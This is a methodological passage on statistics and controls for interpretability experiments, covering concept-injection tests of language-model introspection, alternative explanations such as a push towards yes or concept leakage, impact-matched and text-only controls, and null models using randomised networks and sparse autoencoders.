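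Zhang and Martinez show that ignoring the correlation can produce misleading intervals. They estimated how often their models accepted wrong answers, without giving the statistical model labels for which answers were wrong. When they assumed independence, their 95% intervals missed the true value in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial intervals contained it in 19 of the 21 settings on the balanced half of the data, but did much worse in simulations with very high correlations. Concept injection is an easier problem because the experimenter knows which trials had an injection.

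Mixed-effects models are the usual choice when concepts, prompts and layers all vary in the same experiment. Typically, the model is a logistic regression with a random adjustment for each concept and each prompt. Its baseline rate describes a typical concept, which can differ from the average over concepts. Gemma's median hit rate, for example, is 30%, while its mean is 38.2%.

Comparisons within the same concepts need different treatment. If an experimenter tests every concept at two layers, easy concepts raise both rates, and their influence largely cancels in the difference. Applying a design effect would then correct in the wrong direction, as *Who Gets Named* points out for models tested on the same prompts. The analyst should instead compute the difference for each concept and estimate the uncertainty from the variation in those differences. Lederman and Mahowald tested all 821 concepts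 at every layer, so their data suit this approach.

### More concepts or more samples?

When estimating an average over concepts, testing new concepts is nearly always more useful than running more trials on the same ones. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and the correlation between trials on the same concept is 0.4. A standard error of 2 percentage points requires an effective sample size of 400.

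| Samples per concept | Concepts needed | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 280 | 560 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,040 |
| 20 | 172 | 3,440 |

No number of samples would reach this precision with 50 concepts, because their effective sample size can't exceed 125.

If adding a concept costs C and each sample costs c, a standard result from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of samples per concept:

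m = √( (C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

In concept injection, computing a new steering vector takes one pass through a short prompt, so C is small and the formula gives one or two samples per concept. If preparing each concept took as much work as running ten samples, perhaps because someone had to check the vector by hand, the formula would give about four.

One sample per concept is enough for a valid standard error, but estimating the correlation between samples of the same concept takes at least two. Claims about particular concepts need many more. If a concept's true rate is 20%, its estimated rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points after 20 samples and 4 after 100, which is why *Mechanisms* needed so many trials per concept.

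For a yes-or-no answer, the experimenter may be able to skip sampling. Miller suggests reading the model's probability for the relevant token directly, which removes the sampling noise. This could work for hit rates if the answer reliably begins with yes or no, but not for identification, which depends on the text that follows.

Planning also shows which comparisons an experiment can't settle. Ferrara simulated his design with a beta-binomial model and found that 32 items per condition would give a 95% interval about 1.2 d-prime units wide. For an estimate of 1.75, the interval would run from roughly 1.1 to 2.4.

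### New samples, new concepts and new prompts

The right error bar depends on what the experimenter would change when repeating the experiment. If the repeat uses the same 50 concepts with fresh samples, only sampling noise matters, and the standard error in the example is 1.0 point. If it uses 50 new concepts from the same population, the standard error is 3.7 points, so the naive figure of 1.3 is wrong in both cases.

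The larger error bar applies to new concepts only if the original ones were a fair sample of the population being studied. Results from a random list of common nouns support a claim about common nouns, but not about verbs or a model's own goals, however small the standard error. An experiment on two concepts gives only two observations about concepts, even if it includes thousands of trials.

The same reasoning applies to prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an interpretability study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, counts a prompt, all its paraphrases and every answer to them as one unit. For one measurement, counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance decisions, generates about 45 questions from each underlying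 rule. Questions from the same rule have a correlation close to 0.9, so the whole benchmark is equivalent to about 130 independent questions. *DiagnosticIQ* also compares the top models rule by rule, and none of the four closest comparisons is statistically significant.

Most of the rates for concept injection come from one prompt or a few close variants, so they have no error bar for variation between prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested seven wordings on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Three of them, including one that told the model to be sceptical, gave moderate hit rates and no false positives in both models. A version that demanded a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. Hints about what an injection might feel like raised the false positive rate and lowered the hit rate in both models, as did leaving out any mention of injections. The effect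 therefore survives some rewording. But because the seven prompts were chosen to differ in specific ways, they help find where the effect breaks down and can't show how often it would appear across the prompts that other researchers might write.

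## Could the intervention itself cause the positive answers?

A model may say yes more often after an injection because adding a vector has side effects that produce a yes, and even the name of the right concept, without the model detecting anything. Control trials without an injection can't rule this out. Researchers also need controls that change either the question or the vector while keeping the other fixed.

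### A general push towards yes

The simplest side effect would be a tendency to say yes to everything. Lindsey tested for it by injecting the same concept vectors into Opus 4.1 while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The share of yes answers did not rise. The answers became incoherent at high injection strengths, but not at strength 2, which he used for most of the main experiment.

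Lederman and Mahowald repeated this control on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 20 questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. They used the ten concepts with the highest hit rates in each model, where a push towards yes should be easiest to see, and ran 750 injection trials per question. Before any injection, Qwen answered no to 18 of the questions. On 17 of those, injection produced a yes in fewer than 3% of trials. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%. Llama's only exception was the question of whether snakes have eyelids, at 11.2%.

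On the few questions that the models had answered yes without an injection, the yes rate fell with one. Under injection, Qwen's yes rate was 54.0% on whether it could remember previous conversations and 51.5% on whether a household fire can destroy a diamond, and Llama's was 30.1% on the diamond question. Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, and garbled answers may account for part of the fall. Still, a push towards yes would not lower these rates. Injection may make models less sure of their original answer, whether that answer was yes or no.

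The vector might also make the model inclined to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could now mention bread after either answer, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. If the original 20% also came from 50 trials, the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from about −17 to +13 points. The inclination to talk about bread is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could explain a good part of it.

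Lindsey's most awkward result for the detection account came from asking the model "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Injection roughly doubled the yes rate, but only two answers suggested introspective awareness. In one, after an injection of "memories", the model mentioned "different textures of remembering". The other extra yes answers could have occurred because injection pushed the model towards saying yes to questions about its own state, an effect that questions about unrelated facts would not reveal. The model could also have detected a disturbance but not its content. Lindsey suggests that the original prompt makes detection easier by explaining the set-up.

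### Answer rates and logits

Counting yes answers can miss a push towards yes, according to *Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author ran concept injection on 14 open models from five families and measured logits. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. If the only possible answers are yes and no, and g is the yes logit minus the no logit, then

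P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

When g is far below zero, even a large change in it barely moves the probability. Suppose an injection adds 4 to g whatever the question is:

| Question | g before | P(yes) before | g after | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | 0.005% | −6 | 0.25% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 | 1.8% | 0 | 50% |

The push is the same size in both rows. In 50 trials, the question about the Earth would probably get no yes answers, while the detection question would get about 25. An experimenter who looked only at answer rates would wrongly conclude that injection affects only the detection question. This objection applies to both Lindsey's control and Lederman and Mahowald's answer counts.

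The post therefore compares changes in g:

score = change in g on the detection question − change in g on factual questions

The average score was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16. The author takes this as evidence that, on average, injection has no effect specific to the detection question. But individual models scored far from zero in both directions, with +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B, +3.27 for Llama-3B, −2.79 for OLMo-7B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B. If the average weights the 14 models equally, these four scores alone imply a standard error of at least 0.49 across models. An interval for models in general would then be at least ±1, several times wider than the published one. The author also used the same five injection strengths for every model, although a strength that suits one may be far too weak or too strong for another.

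The value of g before the injection best predicted how much g changed. Answers moved furthest towards yes on questions where a model had strongly favoured no. The author proposes that injection makes the model less certain by shrinking the gap between the yes and no logits, and tested this by reversing the questions. "Is the Earth flat?" became "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question became whether this was a control trial. A push towards yes should strengthen the yes answer to the round-Earth question, whereas a shrinking gap should weaken it.

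The gaps shrank in several models, strongly in Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B. Other models did not fit this pattern. In Mistral-123B, injection moved answers to the factual questions towards yes and answers to the detection question towards no, which is the correct answer when something has been injected. Qwen-14B showed the reverse. The author calls the results very mixed, but reports that the shrinking became much clearer when he plotted individual questions by their starting value.

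If gaps do shrink, the score is biased against detection, because questions that start further from zero have further to move. Suppose injection halves every gap, and real detection adds 3 to the detection question. The flat-Earth question goes from −10 to −5, a change of 5. The detection question goes from −4 to −2 because of the halving, then to +1 because of detection, which is also a change of 5. The score is zero, even though detection has raised the chance of a yes to 73%. A fairer control would use unrelated questions on which the model starts out about as unsure as on the detection question.

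If the model starts with a confident no, shrinking gaps can raise the probability of yes to 50% at most. Gemma3-27B detected some concepts at least 90% of the time, so loss of confidence alone can't explain those cases. It remains a plausible explanation for concepts with low or moderate hit rates.

The LessWrong post and Lederman and Mahowald's estimates also conflict directly over how injection affects unrelated questions. Shrinking gaps should raise the ratio of yes to no on questions that a model answers with no, but Lederman and Mahowald's layer-by-layer estimates show no such rise in most layers. They measured intermediate layers and ten selected concepts, while the LessWrong post used final logits, 50 concepts and a prompt that allowed only yes or no. Any of these differences could contribute to the conflict. It is also unclear how much more the ratio rises on the detection question,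 because Lederman and Mahowald report a rise of 10 to 1,000 times in their main text and a million to a trillion times in an appendix.

### A push towards yes on questions about injections

Unlike the detection question, questions about penguins don't mention a researcher, an experiment or a 50% chance that something has happened. Injection might increase yes answers only in conversations that mention these things.

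Lederman and Mahowald tested this by showing the model a transcript of the usual experiment, described as a conversation with another AI model, and asking whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. They kept the vector active in the model answering the question. That model had no evidence about the other one, yet at many layers it reported an injection about as often as when the question was about itself. They conclude that reports at those layers are probably not genuine, and they base their later experiments on layers and strengths where the model rarely reported an injection in the other model.

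A model could detect an injection and still have a high third-person rate. If an injection creates some internal sign of disturbance, that sign might produce a yes to any question about injections, including one about someone else. A high rate therefore casts more doubt on whether a report is about the model itself than on whether the model registered anything.

They also kept the framing of the experiment but changed what the researcher claimed to do. In one version, he claimed he could give the model the sensation of having hands on half of the trials. With a vector injected at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands. In another version, the question was whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen always said no without an injection, but with one at the same layer and strength, it said yes in 16.3% of its coherent answers. The hit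 rate on the real detection question was 30% to 60% in the settings they compared.

So injection does make Qwen more willing to affirm strange claims within this framing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this cannot fully explain the main experiment, because no false claim got as many yes answers as the true one. They also note that Qwen said yes more often to more plausible claims, which they consider consistent with some genuine access to internal states. But a model merely pushed towards yes would show the same pattern, since its initial preference for no is weaker when the claim is less absurd. For the same reason, subtracting the 29% from the hit rate would not isolate genuine detection. Logits for the hands question and the detection question, with and without injection, would be more informative.

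In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald gave more weight to the third-person control. At some early layers, Qwen reported injections much more often in itself than in the other model. They took this difference as evidence of "direct access", meaning that Qwen did not infer the injection from evidence it could equally have applied to another model.

The third-person prompt was also much longer, because it included the transcript. To separate the effects of length and subject, they wrote long first-person prompts that showed Qwen the same transcript and described it as a conversation with itself. These prompts got about as few reports at the early layers as the third-person prompt did. The difference they had attributed to direct access was apparently caused by prompt length or something else about showing a transcript.

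Lederman and Mahowald then shortened the third-person prompt. The new version addressed "you, Qwen" and asked about injections into a second participant called "Chat". Reports about the other model became far more common than with the long prompt, though they often remained significantly below the first-person rate. The remaining gap favours direct access, but they are now less confident in that conclusion because the result depends so much on wording and the prompt uses an unfamiliar conversational role. Their original control had changed both the subject of the question and the length of the prompt, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

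### Naming the right concept

A correct name does not confirm that the model detected the injection, because an active bread vector also makes the word "bread" more likely. Once the model has written "Yes, I detect a thought about", the vector may supply the rest. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this concept leakage. Combined with a push towards yes, it could produce a complete success under Lindsey's rules, with the yes first and the correct concept after it. Lindsey himself considers the noticing the interesting step, and is not surprised that a model can name the concept once it has noticed an injection.

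*Introspection or entropy?* tests whether a model's "yes" depends on which concept was injected. The prompt asks whether the model detected an injected thought about a particular word, such as oceans. In one condition the author injected the vector for that word, and in the other the vector for a very different concept, such as masquerades. A model that could tell which concept was present should favour "yes" much more in the first condition. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference across the 50 concepts.

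This is evidence against detection of specific concepts in these models, although the post doesn't say how large a difference could have gone undetected. The author thinks a generic response to activation perturbation better explains the result. That response could be a side effect, or the model could be detecting a disturbance without being able to identify its content. The mismatch test can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict the same yes rate whichever concept is injected.

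Lederman and Mahowald favour the explanation that models detect an injection without identifying the concept. Their best-known evidence is the models' wrong guesses. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". In Llama, "apple" was also the most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Most of the remaining wrong guesses in both models were words for familiar, concrete and pleasant things. When Lindsey injected nothing, the most common false reports from the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 were "apple" and "elephant". A model that has answered yes but has no information about the concept would need a default guess, which may be "apple".

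A default guess fits other evidence about Qwen, which gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so Llama's habit of guessing apples needs another explanation. Even in Qwen, a default guess may not fully explain the results. On the question about a special interest in fruits, injection raised Qwen's yes rate to 22.7%, although none of the ten injected concepts was a fruit. The vectors themselves may push Qwen towards fruit.

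The grading weakens the argument from wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald reason that if the detection mechanism were sensitive to content, wrong guesses would tend to resemble the injected concept. But they instructed the grading model to be very lenient and accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, so "weather" counted as correct when "lightning" was injected. With near misses counted as correct, the remaining guesses were bound to be mostly unrelated to the injection. The dominance of "apple" is still striking, but the lack of resemblance is partly due to the scoring rule.

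Their other experiments don't depend on this comparison in the same way. In one, they replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept about to be injected, so that the transcript showed the model saying, for example, "Bread." for no reason. This raised the identification rate more than the hit rate at every layer in both models. For Qwen, the largest gain in identification rate was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and the largest gain in hit rate was from 22.7% to 34.1%. Having the word in the transcript helps a model name the concept, as one would expect if it often has to guess.

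In another experiment they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its answer. The hit rate hardly changed, so the yes answers do not depend on the injection continuing during the answer. Stopping it made no significant difference to how often Qwen named the concept at layers 20 to 40, but at layers 50 to 90 Qwen named it much less often. Much of the naming at the later layers therefore seems to be leakage from a vector that is still active.

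The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct names appeared after about 15 words with injection at layer 20, and after about 43 words with injection at layer 35. In many answers, the yes was clear from the first token. The vector may need time to shift the model from its default guess, or the model may need to write several words before it can identify the concept.

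### When the injection should stop

Even if the injection stops before the answer, the vector is still active while the model reads the question. This may change how the model represents the question, so that it effectively answers a slightly different one. Ferrara calls this probe-encoding perturbation. Switching the injection off before the question begins avoids this problem, because the injection can then affect the model only through what it stored while processing the earlier text.

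Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used this design with a Qwen model in *Latent Introspection*. In a comment on the post *Introspection or entropy?*, one of them objects that the post's experiments left the vector active throughout, which adds noise to the logits and makes it impossible to distinguish concept identification from ordinary steering. With the vector off, *Latent Introspection* still found that the model could pick the injected concept from a list more often than chance.

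Lederman and Mahowald agree that this result shows the effects of an injection persisting after it ends, but they doubt that it shows recognition. Switching off the injection stops it from directly making the concept's name more likely. However, the stored activations from the earlier text still carry the concept, and could have a similar effect when the model reads them back.

One of Lindsey's other experiments has a better control for content. He wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of the conversation, so that the model appeared to have said it. When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model normally called it an accident. If he injected the bread vector into the activations for the text before that reply, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread". As a control, he also injected the vector for a random different word. When comparing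 models, he measured the effect against either that control or trials with no injection, whichever made the effect smaller. Injecting the matching vector only after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect.

The effect of a general push or disturbance should not depend in this way on whether the vector matches the word. So in Opus 4.1, the content of earlier activations affects at least one kind of self-report. The mechanism could be simple, such as comparing a word with the activations that came before it. The experiment also doesn't require the model to detect an injected concept, and its effect was strongest at a different layer from the detection effect, so it can't show that detection in the main experiment depends on content.

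### Would any disturbance do?

Lindsey also injected random vectors, which have no known meaning. Opus 4.1 reported an injection only when these vectors were large. When they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, the model reported an injection on 9 of 100 trials, compared with 0 of 100 control trials (one-sided p of about 0.002), so random vectors do have an effect. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. With both random and reversed vectors, the words that the model claimed to notice followed no clear pattern, and Lindsey suspects that it made them up.

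An injection doesn't need a recognisable meaning to get a yes. Lindsey suggests that models might have a mechanism that responds when activations deviate from what is expected in that context. But random vectors worked less well than concept vectors, even at four times the length used for strength 2. The mechanism may respond only to certain directions, or random vectors may disturb the model less.

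**Norm-matched and impact-matched controls.** A norm-matched control, the usual method, compares a concept vector with a random vector of equal norm, or length. But vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so it may have little effect on later layers. If so, the concept vector gets more yes answers partly because it disrupts the model more.

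An impact-matched control adjusts the random vector until it disturbs the output as much as the concept vector does. Ferrara, whose eight open models did not report interventions better than chance, made this part of his design. The experimenter first needs a measure of disturbance, such as the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If v is the concept vector at strength α and r is a random vector, the experimenter looks for the strength β at which

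D(β · r) = D(α · v)

and then compares the hit rates at those two strengths. Suppose a concept vector gets 20% hits, a random vector of the same norm gets 2%, and a random vector with the same impact gets 15%. The norm-matched comparison suggests an 18-point advantage for concepts, but 13 of those points come from the greater disturbance. Only 5 points are left for anything specific to the concept.

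Matching is difficult. Ferrara achieved it for one model, overshot for a second, and used random vectors of unit length for the other six. Measuring D on neutral text avoids another problem. If the experimenter measures it on the detection question itself, a concept vector that makes the model say yes will count as highly disruptive for that reason, and matching would then remove part of the effect under study.

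An impact-matched control would also be a good test of the claim that detection doesn't depend on content. If models respond only to the amount of disturbance, concept vectors and random vectors with equal impact should have equal hit rates. We can't test this with Lindsey's result of 9 in 100, because he matched the vectors by length rather than impact and used a higher strength than in his main experiment.

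**Extrapolating to zero disturbance.** Another way to separate detection from visible damage is to lower the injection strength gradually. Ferrara defines m̄ as the average margin of hits over false positives, and m₀ as the margin that remains as the disturbance to the output approaches zero. The share of the margin that he attributes to leakage is

λ = 1 − m₀/m̄

If the average margin is 20 points and the extrapolated margin, m₀, is 5, λ is 75%. A clearly positive m₀ would be strong evidence, because the model would be reporting injections that had no measurable effect on its other output. An m₀ of zero would be harder to interpret, because a genuine detector with a threshold would also miss very weak injections, and the formula would then wrongly attribute all its hits to leakage.

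**The text-only observer.** A model may also infer the injection from its own words. To test this, the experimenter gives those words to a separate copy of the model that received no injection and asks it whether the first model was altered. If the observer does as well as the injected model, an outside reader could have worked out everything in the report from the text. Ferrara's full design uses the best of three observers: a copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on such texts. He ran only the copy, which is the weakest of the three.

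This control matters most when the model writes something before it reports. If it writes that a mental state feels "like my typical amphitheaters", an observer has an obvious clue, and Lindsey already excludes such late reports. When the first word of the answer is "yes", the observer has only the prompt, which is the same on injection and control trials, so it can't do better than chance. Lederman and Mahowald's third-person control looks similar but has a different purpose, because the model answering is itself under injection.

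### Manipulating the prompt instead of the activations

All of these controls still compare altered activations with normal ones. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual only on trials where somebody altered its activations. A correct yes could therefore mean that the model detected the alteration, or only that it detected something unusual about its state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separate the two with a "gaslight" condition, in which they leave the activations alone and make the prompt strange. They start the prompt with a long series of statements telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, that it can't stop thinking about it and that nothing else matters. The usual description of the experiment follows.

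In the first test, the models could give only the two answers from the original experiment, injection or no injection. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on none of the control trials, 10.9% of the injection trials, and 48.5% of the trials in which only the prompt had changed. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, the two models that reproduced Lindsey's pattern most clearly, also labelled manipulated prompts as injections.

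These reports are false, but they are not absurd. The model has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi, and the experiment offers no way to say that the prompt is responsible. Singh and colleagues therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer. They tried two versions of the prompt, one written as instructions and one as a conversation. In the conversational version, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

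| Actual trial | Answered "control" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model attributed injections to the two causes about equally often. It also answered "prompt manipulation" more often when they had injected a vector than when they had manipulated the prompt. But the answers are somewhat informative. The model reported an injection on 40.2% of injection trials and 17.3% of manipulated-prompt trials. It reported an intervention of either kind on 78% of injection trials, compared with 45% for manipulated prompts and 34% for controls. In this version, the model noticed injections more readily than manipulated prompts, though it was poor at identifying which kind of intervention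 had occurred. With the prompt written as instructions, the same model was near chance and mostly chose "injection". Qwen3-32B mostly chose "control".

Injecting the vector at an early layer may have made the task harder. In the instruction version, the best setting for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80, whereas Opus 4.1 did best with injection about two thirds of the way through the network. A vector added at layer 2 passes through nearly every layer, much as a change in the text does, so its effects may be unusually hard to tell apart from those of a prompt.

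How a model responds to strange text also depends on how forceful the text is. When Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to say "Bread." instead of "Ok.", neither of their models reported an injection on control trials. Twenty or so insistent sentences, however, were enough to produce such reports.

Singh and colleagues argue that success with two answers can't establish that these models have access to their internal states, because sensitivity to anything irregular would produce the same reports. They do not conclude that the models lack such access. A model might also represent its own state correctly without identifying whether text or a vector had caused it, so the three-answer test demands more than some definitions of introspection require. But it directly tests the narrower claim that the model's reports track interventions on its activations in particular.

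### What each control excludes

| Control | Explanation excluded if the effect survives | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | A push towards yes on every question | Yes rates barely rise in Opus 4.1, Qwen3-235B or Llama 3.1 405B, but the logit evidence conflicts |
| Unrelated questions with the same starting logit gap | A general loss of confidence | The factual questions in *Introspection or entropy?* were not matched in this way |
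| Another route to mentioning the concept | Saying yes as a way to talk about the concept | 18% success in Opus 4.1, against about 20% |
| False or absurd claims in the same framing | A push towards yes in this kind of experiment | Up to 29% yes for hands and 16% for the cow in Qwen3-235B, below the hit rate |
| The same question about another model | Yes answers to any question about injections | Similar rates at many layers, and strong dependence on prompt length |
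| A question about a different concept | A yes that does not depend on content | No significant difference in 14 open models |
| Injection stopped before the answer | Leakage from a vector still active during the answer | Detection barely changes in Qwen3-235B, and naming falls at later layers |
| Injection stopped before the question | Distortion of the question itself | Detection survives in *Latent Introspection* |
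| Norm-matched random vector | A response to the length of the vector alone | 9 reports in 100 trials in Opus 4.1, at a high strength |
| Impact-matched random vector | A response to the amount of disturbance | Ferrara achieved the match in one model |
| Text-only observer | Inference from the model's own output | Needed mainly when the report comes after other text |
| Manipulated prompt, normal activations | A response to anything irregular | Several models often label it an injection |

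## Could the analysis find an effect where none exists?

The controls described so far test why a model answered yes. Much interpretability research instead analyses the model's activations directly. Probes, feature searches and circuit searches can all produce a convincing finding from a network that has learned nothing. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. A feature search looks for directions in activation space that track a concept, and a circuit search looks for the part of the network that produces a behaviour.

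### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found "significant" activity in its brain. A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, the small cubes that make up the image. Testing each one at p < 0.001 means about 130 will pass by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes this kind of error.

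*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model from Google, with random ones. The paper then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this randomized model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and computed every layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences with nontrivial accuracy.

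The correlations and the probe's accuracy have different causes. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to reach p < 0.05, and 600 tests would produce about 30 correlations at that level by chance. The team deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after a correction.

A correction would not remove the probe's result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. A random network gives each word a random but fixed list of numbers, and the random layers scramble these lists without erasing them. Reviews containing "awful" therefore produce different activations from reviews containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. The probe's success does not show that the network itself has learned anything about sentiment.

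### Comparing a trained network with random ones

*The Dead Salmons* proposes a test that compares the trained network with many random ones:

1. Choose a score T, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Run the analysis on the trained network and record T.
3. Give the network new random weights and repeat the whole analysis, including training a new probe. Do this B times.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

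p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

To compare a trained network with B random networks, count the random networks whose effect is at least as large as the trained network's, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. If the researcher picked the best layer of the trained network, they must also pick the best layer of each random network, using the same search.

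The team's claim that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain when the test randomises all the weights is too strong. At a threshold of 0.05, up to one random network in 20 would still pass. Testing 12 layers separately raises that risk, and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p below about 0.004. A test with 100 random networks cannot produce a p-value that small. Using the best layer's score as T would avoid the problem because it would need only one test.

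The test changes some standard probing results considerably. In trained BERT, probes at every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of the network. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a probe with 768 inputs and 900 training sentences may be too noisy to detect a modest gain.

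For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers significantly beat the random networks. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the words themselves. Comparing the network with random networks instead of with guessing avoids crediting it for that information.

The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small open model, and predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The team randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained network's final layers did significantly better than that. This supports the claim that the layers add to the linear map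 of places. It can't show how the embeddings came to contain so much geographic information, because this null model uses the same trained embeddings.

The advantage of the trained network in its final layers was about 25 standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much random networks differ from one another on the same data, so if they barely differ, even a small gain equals many standard deviations. The gain in accuracy or explained variance is more informative, and measuring its uncertainty requires resampling the places or sentences as well as the weights.

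### Interpretable features in random networks

Random networks also produce features that look meaningful. Many feature searches use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at once. To score a feature, researchers have a language model describe the text that activates it, then test whether the description predicts which tokens activate the feature.

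In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. Features from the trained and randomised models often got similar interpretability scores, especially in the larger models, so the method doesn't need a trained network to produce such scores. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The scores then fell to near chance, so the method does need some consistent structure in the input.

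The features themselves did differ. Those in randomised models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. A description such as "the word Tuesday" can predict a feature's activity perfectly, so a high score doesn't distinguish a simple word detector from a learned concept. Heap and colleagues' result is a reason to distrust the score as evidence of learned computation, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

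Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another they let the directions move, but not far from their random starting points. These restricted SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
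|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This null model tests whether a good score requires learned feature directions. The restricted SAEs still learned a great deal from real activations, so the result can't show that the underlying model has no meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. So an SAE can reconstruct activations well with largely the wrong features.

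### Shuffled labels and input-only baselines

A researcher can also keep the trained network and shuffle the labels, which breaks the link between activations and labels but keeps the number of examples in each class. Repeating the analysis on many shuffled sets shows what accuracy the method reaches by overfitting. This check would be useful for *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which sorted concepts into successes and failures with 75.6% accuracy using their steering vectors. Shuffling the hit rates among the 500 concepts and choosing the threshold again each time would show how much of that accuracy comes from the choice of threshold.

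Singh and colleagues instead used shuffling to remove the meaning from a task. They re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who asked whether language models can report on their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues trained a probe to separate ethical violations from acceptable actions in short first-person accounts. They split the probe's scores into two groups and used the groups as labels. They then gave the model up to 499 labelled accounts and asked it to label new ones. They took its good performance as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

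The labels largely follow whether the action is unethical, which a model can judge from the text. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethics labels before training the probe, so the new probe picks out an arbitrary direction in activation space. This direction has no obvious meaning, though every account still has a definite value along it. A model with access to its own activations could in principle still learn the labels, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and 70B fell to near the majority baseline, the accuracy from always giving the more common label.

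An arbitrary direction is also harder to learn. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so even a probe with full access to them might struggle with only 499 examples. Singh and colleagues partly answered this objection by repeating the test with enough examples on a Qwen model that accepts much longer prompts, and accuracy stayed low. Models might still be able to report on the directions they use in their own computation but not on arbitrary ones.

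Ji-An and colleagues also derived labels from principal components, without any ethics labels to shuffle. For these, Singh and colleagues used an input-only baseline, giving a linear probe the average of the token embeddings before any layer had processed them. With the same number of examples, the probe matched or exceeded the language model's accuracy, so the task doesn't require access to later activations.

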